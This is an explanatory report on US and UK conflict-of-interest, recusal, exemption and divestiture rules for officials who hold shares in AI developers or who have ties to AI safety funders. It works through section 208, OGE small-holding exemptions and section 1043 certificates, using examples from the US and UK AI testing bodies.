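# Conflict-of-interest and recusal rules for officials tied to AI developers or AI safety funders

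## Officials with ties to AI companies and safety funders, and the rules they meet

Conflict-of-interest rules limit what public officials may do when their private interests overlap with their public work. Most of these rules were written long before modern AI, for cases such as a procurement officer who owns shares in a bidder or an inspector who used to work at the factory being inspected. Since 2023, the United States and Britain have each set up a government body to test the most capable AI models for dangers, and each has placed AI advisers close to its head of government. People with the expertise for these jobs have often gained it at the companies that build AI systems or at nonprofits that study their risks. They may own shares in an AI company, have to deal with former colleagues, or receive a salary paid by a philanthropy.

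Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. Safety funders are philanthropies that fund work to reduce AI risks, which range from terrorists misusing a model to humans losing control of one. The main safety funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

### Conflict, appearance and bias

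An official has a conflict of interest when a private interest could improperly influence their judgment, whether or not it does. For example, an official who owns $50,000 of stock in an AI developer has a conflict when deciding whether that developer's model passes a security test, because the decision could change the value of the stock. The conflict exists even if the official is scrupulous and fails the model. A brokerage statement and a job description are enough to establish it, without evidence of the official's motives.

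An apparent conflict needs less. The facts would lead a sensible outsider to doubt the official's impartiality, although the official may have nothing to gain. Suppose the official in the example used to work for the developer, left in the spring and sold every share last month. A favourable test result now earns the official nothing, but people would still wonder about old loyalties. US regulations deal with this case through a hypothetical observer. Under the rule in the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships*, employees must consider whether their circumstances "would cause a reasonable person to question their impartiality". (The Office of Government Ethics, or OGE, is the agency that writes ethics rules for the executive branch.)

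Bias is a leaning in how a person weighs evidence, and a person can be biased without having a private interest. An official who has never owned a share or worked in the industry can be convinced that AI companies are reckless, or that fears about AI are fantasy, and read every test result accordingly, while someone with a large shareholding can judge a model fairly. Ethics rules deal mostly with conflicts and appearances, which outsiders can check. Bias is harder to prove, and it is hard to distinguish from simply having a view about AI, which may be why the government hired the person.

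### Three kinds of tie

The simplest tie is owning shares in a frontier AI company. An employee of the US testing centre who owns Microsoft stock and helps evaluate a Microsoft model has a financial interest in the result. In 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Microsoft and Google's parent company are publicly traded, so an official can own shares in them without having worked in technology.

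Money from a safety funder usually reaches an official less directly. For example, a think tank researcher might spend a year on loan to a federal agency, drafting guidance on AI testing, while the think tank keeps paying the researcher's salary from a Coefficient Giving grant. The funder does not ordinarily profit from strict guidance, so the concern is less about profit than about the researcher's dependence on the funder. The researcher may hope for another grant after the year ends, and may know what guidance the funder would prefer.

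Past work for a safety organisation, or membership of one, can matter even when no money is involved. Suppose an official spent three years at a nonprofit that studies AI risk, still goes to its workshops, and now helps decide whether it receives a government grant. Officials do face choices of this kind. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams, according to *Director AISI*, the institute's June 2026 advertisement for a new head. Ideological ties are harder to identify than ties to a particular organisation, which are at least a matter of record. An ideological tie is a shared belief, cause or community that may shape an official's judgment without any financial interest. Two officials who both think advanced AI could be catastrophic may have nothing else in common, and one of them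 may never have belonged to any group.

The same person might work at a nonprofit that depends on a safety funder's grants, move to Anthropic, receive shares there, and then join the government. The shares, the former employers and the person's personal beliefs would each raise a separate question under the rules.

### The offices

White House advisers set the general direction of US policy on AI. In October 2026 President Donald Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as "AI czar", an informal title for the administration's AI coordinator. Clayton will lead a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Duster (2026), *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. The investor David Sacks, who was AI czar earlier in Trump's term, was an outside adviser by July, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out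 in a year*. The same article describes an example of the broad policy that advisers at this level largely deal with, an executive order the White House considered that would have set conditions for American companies hosting Chinese models. The breadth of a policy affects whether the main US conflict rules apply, because they cover a "particular matter", which is government business focused on specific persons or on a discrete, identifiable class of them.

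Defence officials who buy AI are at the other end of that scale, since a contract has named parties. Their decisions can also shift a lot of business at once. Straight Arrow News reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. An official with shares in Anthropic would have stood to lose from that decision, while one with shares in a competitor might have gained.

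The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names in three years. It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in the government, so its staff deal constantly with the companies whose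 products they test.

Its leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. One director lasted four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story.

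Control of the centre has also been shifting toward the White House. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. If White House officials supervise the testers, the officials' own interests in AI companies become a conflict-of-interest concern for test results as well as for policy.

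Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025. His statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), explained that the new name better fitted a team that works on serious risks with security implications, not on free speech or discrimination. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, also announced an AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI. A month later Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the prime minister, replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the intelligence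 agency GCHQ (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). The director and a chief research officer jointly run the institute, which has about 200 staff.

AISI cannot order a company to do anything. Its influence comes from early access to models and from the weight others give its findings. It keeps much of its research private, and the American centre stopped publishing its assessments during 2026. When outsiders cannot check the work, they have to rely more on their trust in the people who do it, so a tester's shares or former employer matter more.

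### Four responses and two legal traditions

An official with a conflict can respond in four ways. Take the testing-centre employee with Microsoft stock.

- Disclosure means reporting the shares, either to ethics officials or to the public. This leaves the conflict in place but lets someone else see it and decide what to do.
- Divestiture means selling the shares or giving them up, so that the test result no longer affects the employee's wealth.
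- Recusal means taking no part in the matter. The employee keeps the shares, and colleagues handle Microsoft.
- A waiver is a written decision that lets a US official act on a matter despite a financial interest in it. The employee keeps both the shares and the work.

Divestiture, recusal and waivers burden different parties. Divestiture may require the official to give up future gains. Recusal deprives the office of the official's expertise on the matters that official may know best. A waiver leaves the public with the risk of a biased decision, on the assurance that the interest is too small or remote to matter, or that the need for the official outweighs it.

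A US criminal statute, Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, bars executive-branch employees from "participating personally and substantially" in a particular matter that will affect their own financial interests or those of certain people with whom they have ties, according to the Office of Government Ethics summary *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). The text in NIH's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* expressly includes special government employees, the temporary officials whom the government expects to serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, so working part-time does not exempt a White House adviser.

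Detailed regulations add a second layer of rules, mainly to address the appearance of bias. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention explains the procedure to its staff in *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*. Employees first ask whether a matter with specific parties, such as a contract or grant, affects their household's finances or involves someone with whom they have a "covered relationship", such as a business partner. If so, they ask whether a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, and if the answer is yes, they stay out of the matter unless the agency authorises them to take part. General rulemaking does not count as a matter with specific parties, so this procedure would apply to an official negotiating a testing agreement with a former employer, but ordinarily not to one drafting rules for the whole industry.

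British practice relies mostly on codes of conduct and agreements with individual officials. When Suzanne Ashman became managing partner of Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies, in August 2026, the unit announced that she would stand aside from decisions touching "any real or perceived conflicts". She had agreed the details with the Permanent Secretary, the department's senior civil servant, according to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). The phrase covers both actual and apparent conflicts, which US law addresses in separate instruments. An arrangement like this can closely fit one person's circumstances, but it depends a good deal on the judgment of the official who approves it. Breaking it does not in itself carry the threat of prosecution that breaking section 208 does.

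### The small pool of recruits

Governments rarely adopt the simplest policy, hiring only people with no ties, for technical posts, because so much knowledge of frontier models is held inside the companies that build them. In mid-2026 the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI) was a former head of OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI presents these backgrounds as a qualification, alongside its more than 100 technical staff from industry, academic and nonprofit labs. The appointments of Beaumont from GCHQ and Raman from Purdue suggest that top posts are easier to fill from outside AI companies than technical jobs that involve breaking new models' safeguards.

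AISI staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The director's advertised salary was £100,000 to £162,500.

Selling shares can cost far more than the drop in pay. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake worth £10,000 in early 2023 would be worth £2.25 million, before dilution by later share issues. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right. Not every candidate will agree, and those with the most to lose will often be people who joined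 a leading company early and know it best.

Recusal is less of a burden on the recruit, but it works badly for someone who has many interests or whose job involves only a few companies. De Zoete has invested in over a hundred start-ups, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. An official with a portfolio like that needs to check each new piece of business against a long list. An official tied only to one frontier developer has less to check, but a testing body deals with just a handful of such companies, so recusal from one removes a large part of the work.

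A government can also decide that a tie disqualifies a candidate altogether. Collin Burns, who directed the US centre for four days, lost the post over his ties to Anthropic, Straight Arrow News reported. Ethics law may not explain much of his removal, since the administration was already in open dispute with the company. Strictness about ties did not cause all of the later turnover either. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. But the department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and it had not done so by November.

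## The federal crime of acting on a matter that affects one's own holdings

Whether a recruit can keep AI company shares and still do a government job depends mainly on section 208 of the U.S. Code's title *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which Congress enacted in 1962. A prosecutor must prove that an official covered by the statute took part, personally and substantially, in a particular matter, knowing that they, or someone whose interests the law treats as theirs, had a financial interest in it. The offence does not require a bribe, a bad decision or an actual profit.

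OGE interprets these terms in a regulation, 5 CFR part 2640, *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). The regulation includes dozens of short examples about meat packers, drug companies and frequent flyer schemes. Applying them to AI takes some reasoning by analogy.

### Who can commit the offence, and how

Section 208 covers employees of the executive branch, independent agencies and the District of Columbia government, as well as the directors and staff of Federal Reserve banks. It also covers special government employees, paid or unpaid, including an unpaid White House adviser with such an appointment. Another section of the same chapter excludes the President, the Vice President, members of Congress and federal judges.

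To participate personally is to participate directly, and the regulation counts "direct and active supervision" of a subordinate as direct participation. The head of a testing centre therefore participates personally by closely supervising the team that evaluates a model, even without working on the model, but not merely by being senior to that team.

Participation is substantial if it matters to the outcome, even if it doesn't decide the outcome. The statute lists recommendations, advice and investigation alongside decisions and approvals, so a junior analyst whose memo goes up to the decision-maker can qualify. Time spent is a poor guide, since approving one critical step may be substantial and a long run of peripheral tasks may not be. In one of the regulation's examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company her agency is investigating for fraud. The investigators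 ask her whether the agency has room to hire more staff for the case. She can answer because her part in the investigation is only administrative. A technician who sets up laptops for a model evaluation is in much the same position, unlike an engineer who chooses which dangerous capabilities to test for.

### Whose interests count as the official's own

The law attributes other people's financial interests to the official in five cases:

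- the official's spouse
- the official's minor child
- a general partner, meaning a co-owner in a business partnership
- an organisation that the official serves as officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
- a person or organisation with whom the official is negotiating for a job, or has an arrangement about one

The list does not include adult children, parents, siblings, unmarried partners or former employers. The omission of former employers matters a good deal in AI, where many officials used to work for a lab but few still do. A past job alone does not trigger section 208, although shares from that job do.

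The spouse rule attributes only the spouse's own financial interests to the official, so a matter that affects the spouse's employer is not automatically disqualifying. In the regulation's example, a government lawyer is suing several large companies, one of which employs his wife. She earns a salary with no stock or profit-linked bonus, and nothing suggests that the case threatens her job. He has no disqualifying interest, although he must still consider the separate impartiality rule, which covers the appearance of bias (5 CFR 2635.502). An official married to an AI researcher would often have a disqualifying interest in a similar case, because AI companies commonly pay staff partly in equity and the researcher's shares would count as the official's own.

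The prohibition also covers the financial interests of a nonprofit on whose board an official sits, even if the seat is unpaid. If an official is a trustee of a research organisation that has applied for a federal grant, the organisation's interest in the grant disqualifies the official from acting on the application, even though the official would receive none of the money.

### Knowledge, and a direct and predictable effect

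In section 208, the words "to his knowledge" refer to the financial interest. An official whose spouse bought shares in a lab without mentioning it does not violate the section by working on that lab's contract, at least until the official finds out. Not knowing the law is a weaker defence, because the penalty provision has a heavier tier for wilful violations, which implies that a person can commit the basic offence without acting wilfully.

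A financial interest, for these purposes, is the potential for gain or loss as a result of government action on the matter. OGE's regulation adds that the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss, even if the gain or loss comes years later. It is not direct if it depends on speculative or unrelated events, or reaches the official only through the general economy. An effect is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will happen. Nobody has to estimate the amount, and even a very small gain or loss counts.

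In one of the regulation's examples, an environmental engineer who used to work for a waste company now checks its compliance with hazardous waste rules. The engineer will receive a fixed pension of $500 a month from the company. Nothing suggests that the checks could affect the company's ability to pay, so the pension creates no disqualifying interest. If the company had paid the engineer in shares instead, the checks could have affected their value. Similarly, a former Microsoft employee's government work could affect the value of their Microsoft stock without affecting the company's ability to pay them a fixed pension.

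### The penalties

Under section 216 of the U.S. Code (*Penalties and injunctions*), a person who violates section 208 faces up to one year in prison, a fine, or both. If the violation is wilful, the maximum prison term is five years. Before 1989, every violation carried the same maximum of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The Attorney General can instead bring a civil case, which requires proving only that the violation more likely than not occurred. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, the civil penalty is up to $50,000 for each violation or the amount the person received or was offered for the prohibited conduct, whichever is greater.

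Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two in an incomplete tally for fiscal year 2026. The executive branch has roughly two million civilian employees, so for most officials the law's practical effect comes earlier, when an ethics lawyer tells them which assignments to refuse.

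### Named parties, classes and broad policy

Government business falls into three types, and section 208 covers two of them.

The law is easy to apply to matters involving specific parties, which concern identified people or companies. Examples include a contract, a grant application, an investigation, and a testing agreement with one developer.

A particular matter of general applicability involves no specific parties but focuses on a discrete and identifiable class. OGE's standard example is a regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies. Another example is an export rule covering every domestic company that sells portable computers.

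Section 208 does not cover the third type, broad policy, which is directed at a large and diverse group. Examples include safety rules for every employer in the United States and general advice to the President about economic growth.

A project can change type as it develops. OGE treats a proposal for sweeping health care reform as broad policy, but it treats work on a section that caps prescription drug prices as a particular matter, because that section focuses on drug companies. Deciding how to respond to the invasion of an ally is broad policy until the discussion turns to shutting a particular oil pipeline.

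The statute's history suggests that "particular matter" covers more than matters with named parties. In 1987 and 1988 Congress passed provisions limiting the term to such matters for employees of the Interior Department and the Indian Health Service, which would have been unnecessary if the term were already that narrow. Congress repealed the restriction in 1989.

### Whether frontier AI developers form a class

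A rule that applied only to the developers of the most capable models would almost certainly be a particular matter, even if it did not name them. These developers are far fewer than the country's meat packers, they are in the same line of business, and anyone in the industry could list most of them. If the rule applied to any company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, officials would still know roughly whom they were regulating.

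What counts is the group at which a rule is directed. OGE treats a cap on drug prices as focused on drug companies, even though drug prices affect nearly everyone, so frontier AI's broad effects don't by themselves make a rule about it a matter concerning the whole public. The group of companies covered could change as new ones reach the threshold, but companies also enter and leave meat packing.

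A better objection is that "frontier AI developer" has no settled definition. An official who writes a speech about the promise and dangers of frontier AI may not have an identifiable group of companies in mind. The objection loses its force once someone drafts a rule, because a rule has to specify whom it binds. Whether the companies form an identifiable group therefore depends more on the document the official is working on than on the label.

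Many AI policies fall between these cases. A privacy law for every business that uses AI resembles the safety rules for all employers, while an export control on advanced AI chips resembles the portable computer rule. In 2026 the White House considered an order on American companies hosting Chinese models. Companies that host AI models are arguably an identifiable class, even though the order sounds like high-level foreign policy, so an adviser with shares in one would have had reason to ask for legal advice before working on it.

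The line between classes and broad policy depends on a policy's focus, not on how much money is at stake. A national strategy to speed up the use of AI across the economy could do more for a lab's shareholders than any single contract, yet an official who owns shares in the lab may still write it. There is generally a strong case for drawing the line here, because if broad policy counted, hardly anyone with savings could work on taxes or economic growth. The case is weaker for AI, where a handful of companies might collect much of the benefit from a policy nominally for everyone.

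### Small holdings of listed shares and funds

Section 208 has no minimum amount, but Congress let OGE exempt interests that are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect an official's integrity (eCFR, *§ 2640.101 Purpose*). OGE has exempted several kinds of common investment.

| Holding | Type of matter | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares in a party to the matter | Specific parties | $15,000 in all affected parties combined |
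| Listed shares in a company that is affected but is not a party | Specific parties | $25,000 in all affected companies, parties included |
| Listed shares in companies in the affected class | General applicability, such as a regulation | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |
| Funds concentrated in the affected sector | Any particular matter | $50,000 in all such funds combined |
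| Diversified mutual funds | Any particular matter affecting the fund's holdings | None |

The limits apply to a household's combined holdings. An official who owns $8,000 of stock in a bidder, and whose spouse owns another $8,000, is over the $15,000 limit and cannot help evaluate the bids.

A rise in a stock's price can put an employee over the limit. In one example, an employee monitors a computer company's contract while holding less than $15,000 of its stock, and the holding's value then rises to $17,500. Once the employee knows about the increase, they must stop work on the matter, obtain a waiver or sell the excess. OGE suggests a standing order for a broker to sell stock whenever the holding passes $15,000, which seems sensible for anyone who owns a volatile technology stock.

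A fund is diversified if it has no stated policy of concentrating on one industry, business, foreign country or US state. An S&P 500 index fund therefore qualifies, even when a few technology companies make up much of its value. A fund marketed as a way to invest in AI would normally be a sector fund. The $50,000 limit covers exchange-traded funds as well as mutual funds, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Sector Mutual and Exchange Traded Funds (Sector Funds)*. If a sector fund owns something outside its sector, such as bank stock in a utilities fund, the official can work on matters affecting the bank, whatever the size of the official's investment in the fund.

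These limits are old, and inflation has steadily reduced their real value. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the basic share limit from $5,000 to $15,000 and created the sector fund exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) still gave 2002 as the date of the last change to the share limits. In July 2026, the only current rulemaking on the Office of Government Ethics' *Public Participation Opportunities* page concerned financial reporting by certain career employees.

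An agency can also impose a stricter rule of its own. According to Office of Government Ethics records, in February 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission barred its employees from owning funds that concentrate on the companies it directly regulates, even if they hold less than $50,000.

### Why unlisted shares get no exemption

The share exemptions apply only to "publicly traded" securities, apart from some government bonds. Shares meet the regulation's definition if the company has registered them with the Securities and Exchange Commission and they trade on a recognised stock exchange or through NASDAQ. Shares in a private company don't qualify, however large the company is. This is true even if the company occasionally arranges for staff to sell shares to approved buyers, as some private AI companies do.

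As a result, an official can help assess a contract bid from Microsoft while owning $14,000 of its stock, but cannot help assess one from a private lab while owning $500 of the lab's stock. This difference seems hard to justify by the size of the temptation alone. One practical justification is that the limits depend on market value, and private shares have no daily market price. Their latest valuation may come from a funding round many months ago, so an official could own well over $15,000 of them without any reliable way to tell.

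Among the large AI developers, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI grew very large as private companies. An ethics official reviewing shares in such a company has to check whether it is listed at the time of the work, because the exemptions become available only when its shares begin trading on an exchange. Announcing a plan to go public does not make them available. Even after a listing, most early employees would not qualify, because their holdings are likely to be far above the limits.

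Listed companies also own parts of private ones. Amazon and Alphabet have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. An official with $20,000 of Amazon stock who assesses an Anthropic contract is under the $25,000 limit for stock in affected companies that are not parties to the matter. An official with $30,000 would have to work out whether the contract has a direct and predictable effect on Amazon.

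### Options, unvested stock, venture funds and pledges

People who have worked in AI often hold something more complicated than ordinary shares.

**Vested shares** belong to the official outright, so the official has a disqualifying interest in any matter that would directly and predictably affect their value. The exception is publicly traded shares when the household's holdings are below the relevant limit. Restrictions on selling don't remove the conflict, because the official still stands to gain or lose.

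**Unvested stock** is equity that an employee will receive only after meeting some condition, usually a period of further service. Companies commonly cancel it when someone leaves, and the former employee then has no interest in it. But if the company lets the stock keep vesting, or if the remaining condition is an event such as a stock market listing, the official could still gain if the company does well. That potential gain fits OGE's definition of a financial interest. A promise of future shares is hard to fit within the regulation's definition of a security, which lists common and preferred stock, several kinds of bond and limited partnership interests. On that wording, the small-holding exemptions would not cover such a promise even after the company's shares were listed.

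**Options** give their holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose an official can buy 1,000 shares at $10 each when they are worth $50, for a gain of $40,000. If a government contract lifts the share price by 20 percent, to $60, the gain rises by 25 percent, to $50,000, so the contract affects the option proportionally more than the shares. The definition of a security does not mention options, so an official should not count on the $15,000 exemption, even for options on a listed company. An option whose fixed price is above the current share price can still be a financial interest, because it may become valuable and the law covers potential gains.

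**Venture fund interests** expose an investor to the start-ups that the fund owns. Most investors in such a fund are limited partners, who supply money but do not manage the fund. A limited partnership interest is a security, but a typical venture fund is neither publicly traded nor a mutual fund, which must register as an investment company. It therefore does not qualify for the exemption for diversified funds, even if it invests in a hundred start-ups. An official who does not know what the fund owns lacks the knowledge that the offence requires, but venture funds usually report their holdings to investors.

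The firm that manages the fund may also create a problem, because it is usually the fund's general partner, and section 208 attributes a general partner's interests to the official. OGE exempts those interests if the official is a limited partner in a partnership with at least 100 limited partners. The exemption covers only the general partner's interests, so the official still has to consider the start-ups in which the fund has invested.

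**Shares pledged to charity** still belong to the official until they are transferred. A donor who has promised to give away 80 percent of their equity can usually still decide when to give it, and may receive a tax deduction that grows with the equity's value. A legally binding pledge of specific shares is less clear-cut because the charity will receive any gain, but an official who still holds title would be unwise to rely on that argument without written advice.

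A completed, irrevocable gift of shares normally ends the donor's interest in them. But if the official is a director, trustee or employee of the charity that received the shares, the charity's interests count as the official's own. OGE exempts some investments held by tax-exempt organisations, but only publicly traded shares and certain government bonds, and only if the official does not choose the investments and the organisation has no other significant tie to the company. An official who gave private lab shares to a foundation and sat on its board would therefore still have a conflict when the lab bid for a contract.

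### One official and four tasks

Suppose a Commerce Department official worked for an AI lab three years ago, still owns $400,000 of its vested, unlisted shares, and has no waiver. Within one month, the official's managers propose four assignments.

The first is to assess the lab's bid for a government contract. Section 208 bars this because the bid is a matter involving specific parties and winning it would bring the lab revenue. The official could not avoid the bar by scoring only the competing bids, since they are part of the same competition and marking them down helps the lab. The bar applies no matter how small the gain.

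The second task, running a safety test on a rival lab's model, is the hardest of the four. The test is a particular matter, but the official's own lab is not a party, so the official is barred only if the result would have a direct and predictable effect on that lab's value. OGE's nearest example involves a new lung cancer drug. A member of the committee reviewing it owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar drug, whose sales would fall if the new one won approval. The member has a financial interest in the review and may take part only because the stock is listed and worth less than $25,000. That exemption does not cover the official's unlisted lab shares.

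The comparison holds if the safety test works like a drug approval. If a federal agency will buy a model from one of the two labs, and failing the test would eliminate the rival, Section 208 bars the official from running the test. If instead the test is voluntary and confidential, and the rival may release its model whatever the result, any benefit to the official's lab depends on several uncertain steps, so Section 208 probably does not apply. A cautious ethics adviser would still assign the test to someone else, because a confidential result can leak or later influence a purchase.

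The third task is to draft a rule for the few largest AI developers. Section 208 bars this too if the official's lab is one of them, because the rule is a particular matter of general applicability and the cost of complying would fall directly on the lab. The criminal statute is broader here than the impartiality rule, which ordinarily doesn't cover rulemaking. If the official's lab were too small to be covered by the rule, the official would need to consider whether burdening its larger competitors would predictably help it, as it often would in a market with so few companies.

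The fourth task is to help write a national plan for AI in schools. Section 208 allows this because the plan is broad policy, concerning pupils, teachers, school districts, publishers and software companies of every size. It is allowed even though the official's lab might sell a great deal to schools because of the plan. But if the drafters begin to discuss something narrower, such as a pilot programme using the lab's chatbot or a price cap on the few models capable of running a tutoring service, the official has to leave that part of the work to others.

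If the official sold all the shares, section 208 would no longer bar any of these tasks, and a certificate of divestiture might let the official defer the tax on the sale. A waiver would also lift the bar, but only for the work it covered.

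## Selling AI company shares before or after taking office

Nominees for senior US posts usually decide before the Senate vote which shares they will sell. They commit to the sales in an ethics agreement, a letter to the ethics office of the department they hope to join. The Office of Government Ethics publishes these letters, including the twelve-page one that Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, wrote on 20 March 2025 as the nominee for Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

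Michael promised to sell 33 holdings, including shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia and stakes in more than a dozen venture funds. He would keep his shares in Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Cerebras Systems, which makes AI chips, and recuse himself from matters that affected them. The Defense Department accepted this for Cerebras because recusal would not substantially limit his ability to do the job. Whether an official must sell therefore depends on the job as well as the asset. A research chief can avoid one chip maker but could do little work on AI if he had to avoid Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

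Officials have at most three months to carry out an ethics agreement, counted from Senate confirmation or, if the post doesn't need confirmation, from the date of the agreement. The Office of Government Ethics can allow longer in cases of "unusual hardship", according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. The regulation's example is a defence nominee who recently acquired stock in the aircraft company he works for and would forfeit his profit under securities law if he sold too soon.

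Michael's letter gave him 90 days to sell the 33 holdings. He promised to stay out of matters affecting each one until he had sold it, and said he had checked that he could sell them all in time. He also had to certify his compliance within those 90 days. OGE publishes these certifications, so a missing one can alert outsiders to a missed deadline. Campaign Legal Center (2025), a watchdog group, asked OGE in July to enforce its agreement with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had not publicly filed his certification.

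Some nominees decline to sell. Michael Obadal, Trump's nominee for Under Secretary of the Army, had spent two years as an executive at the weapons maker Anduril Industries and held $250,000 to $500,000 of its equity. According to The Intercept (2025), he wrote in his ethics agreement that he would keep it. Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a "textbook conflict of interest". Section 208 does not forbid officials from owning such shares, so a nominee who accepts enough recusals can keep almost any holding unless the department or the Senate insists on a sale.

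### The certificate of divestiture

Selling shares that have risen a lot in value normally brings a large tax bill, which could deter people from entering government. To address this, Congress enacted section 1043 of the tax code, which lets an official use a four-step procedure to postpone the tax on a sale made to avoid a conflict of interest.

1. The official asks for a certificate of divestiture through the department's ethics office. OGE issues one if the sale is needed to comply with conflict-of-interest rules, and the certificate identifies the property.
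2. The official sells the property. The certificate has to come first, as CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations makes clear, so someone who sells and then applies is too late.
3. Within 60 days, the official puts the proceeds into "permitted property", which means US government debt or diversified funds, such as an S&P 500 index fund. Some agencies narrow the choice further, according to CustomsMobile.
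4. The official elects on their tax return to defer the gain.

Suppose an official paid $500,000 for shares in an AI company and sells them for $15 million, a gain of $14.5 million. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 23.8 percent (a 20 percent capital gains tax plus a 3.8 percent tax on investment income). Without a certificate, the official would owe about $3.45 million. With a certificate, the official would owe nothing for now if they reinvested the full $15 million. Under the U.S. Code (2015), any proceeds the official does not reinvest count as taxable gain, up to the total gain. If the official reinvested only $10 million, the other $5 million would be taxable and the bill would be $1.19 million.

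The government can still collect the tax later. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §1043*, the deferred gain reduces the new investments' tax basis, the cost from which the tax authorities measure profit. In the example, the official's $15 million of index funds has a basis of $500,000, so selling them the next day would produce the same $14.5 million gain and the same tax. The official benefits from waiting because the $3.45 million stays invested, and at a 5 percent return it would earn about $170,000 a year.

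Executive-branch employees and federal judges can use section 1043, and so can a spouse or a minor or dependent child whose property the law attributes to the official. Special government employees cannot use it, so an AI expert who joins the White House as a temporary adviser and has to sell shares pays the full tax at once, even though section 208 applies to such advisers too.

As the statute is worded, a nominee who sells before becoming an official cannot defer tax on the gain. Nominees with large untaxed gains therefore have a strong reason to wait until after taking office to sell, even though the law is meant to remove conflicts.

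Certificates of divestiture are common. The Office of Government Ethics' public index numbers its 2025 entries up to at least 319, although some of these are waivers. Six of those entries are for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The index also lists a 2024 certificate for Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became head of AI safety at the US testing centre. The index does not show which assets either of them sold.

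### Why private shares are slow to sell

An official can sell Microsoft shares in seconds, but selling shares in a private AI company may take months and is sometimes impossible.

Private companies commonly restrict share transfers. A shareholder may need the board's consent, and the company or its existing investors often have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. People who own their stake through a vehicle that holds shares for several investors may also need the consent of the vehicle's manager.

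Selling is easier during a tender offer, when the company or an investor it has approved offers to buy shares at a set price for a limited time. But the company decides when to hold one, who can take part and how much each person can sell. If an official's 90 days fall between two tender offers, the official may have to look for a private buyer and accept a discount.

Then the buyer and seller have to agree on a price. Suppose investors paid $100 a share in the company's last funding round, eight months ago. They bought preferred shares, whose holders are paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. Employees usually own common shares, which an appraiser has valued at $60 for tax purposes. Brokers say that outsiders would pay $130. Someone with 10,000 common shares could defend a valuation of $600,000 or $1.3 million.

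The uncertainty matters for ethics as well as for the official's finances. A buyer who overpays may in effect be giving the official a gift, and that buyer could be the AI company itself or an investor with business before the official's department. Outsiders can't judge whether the price was fair unless they know what it was and who paid it.

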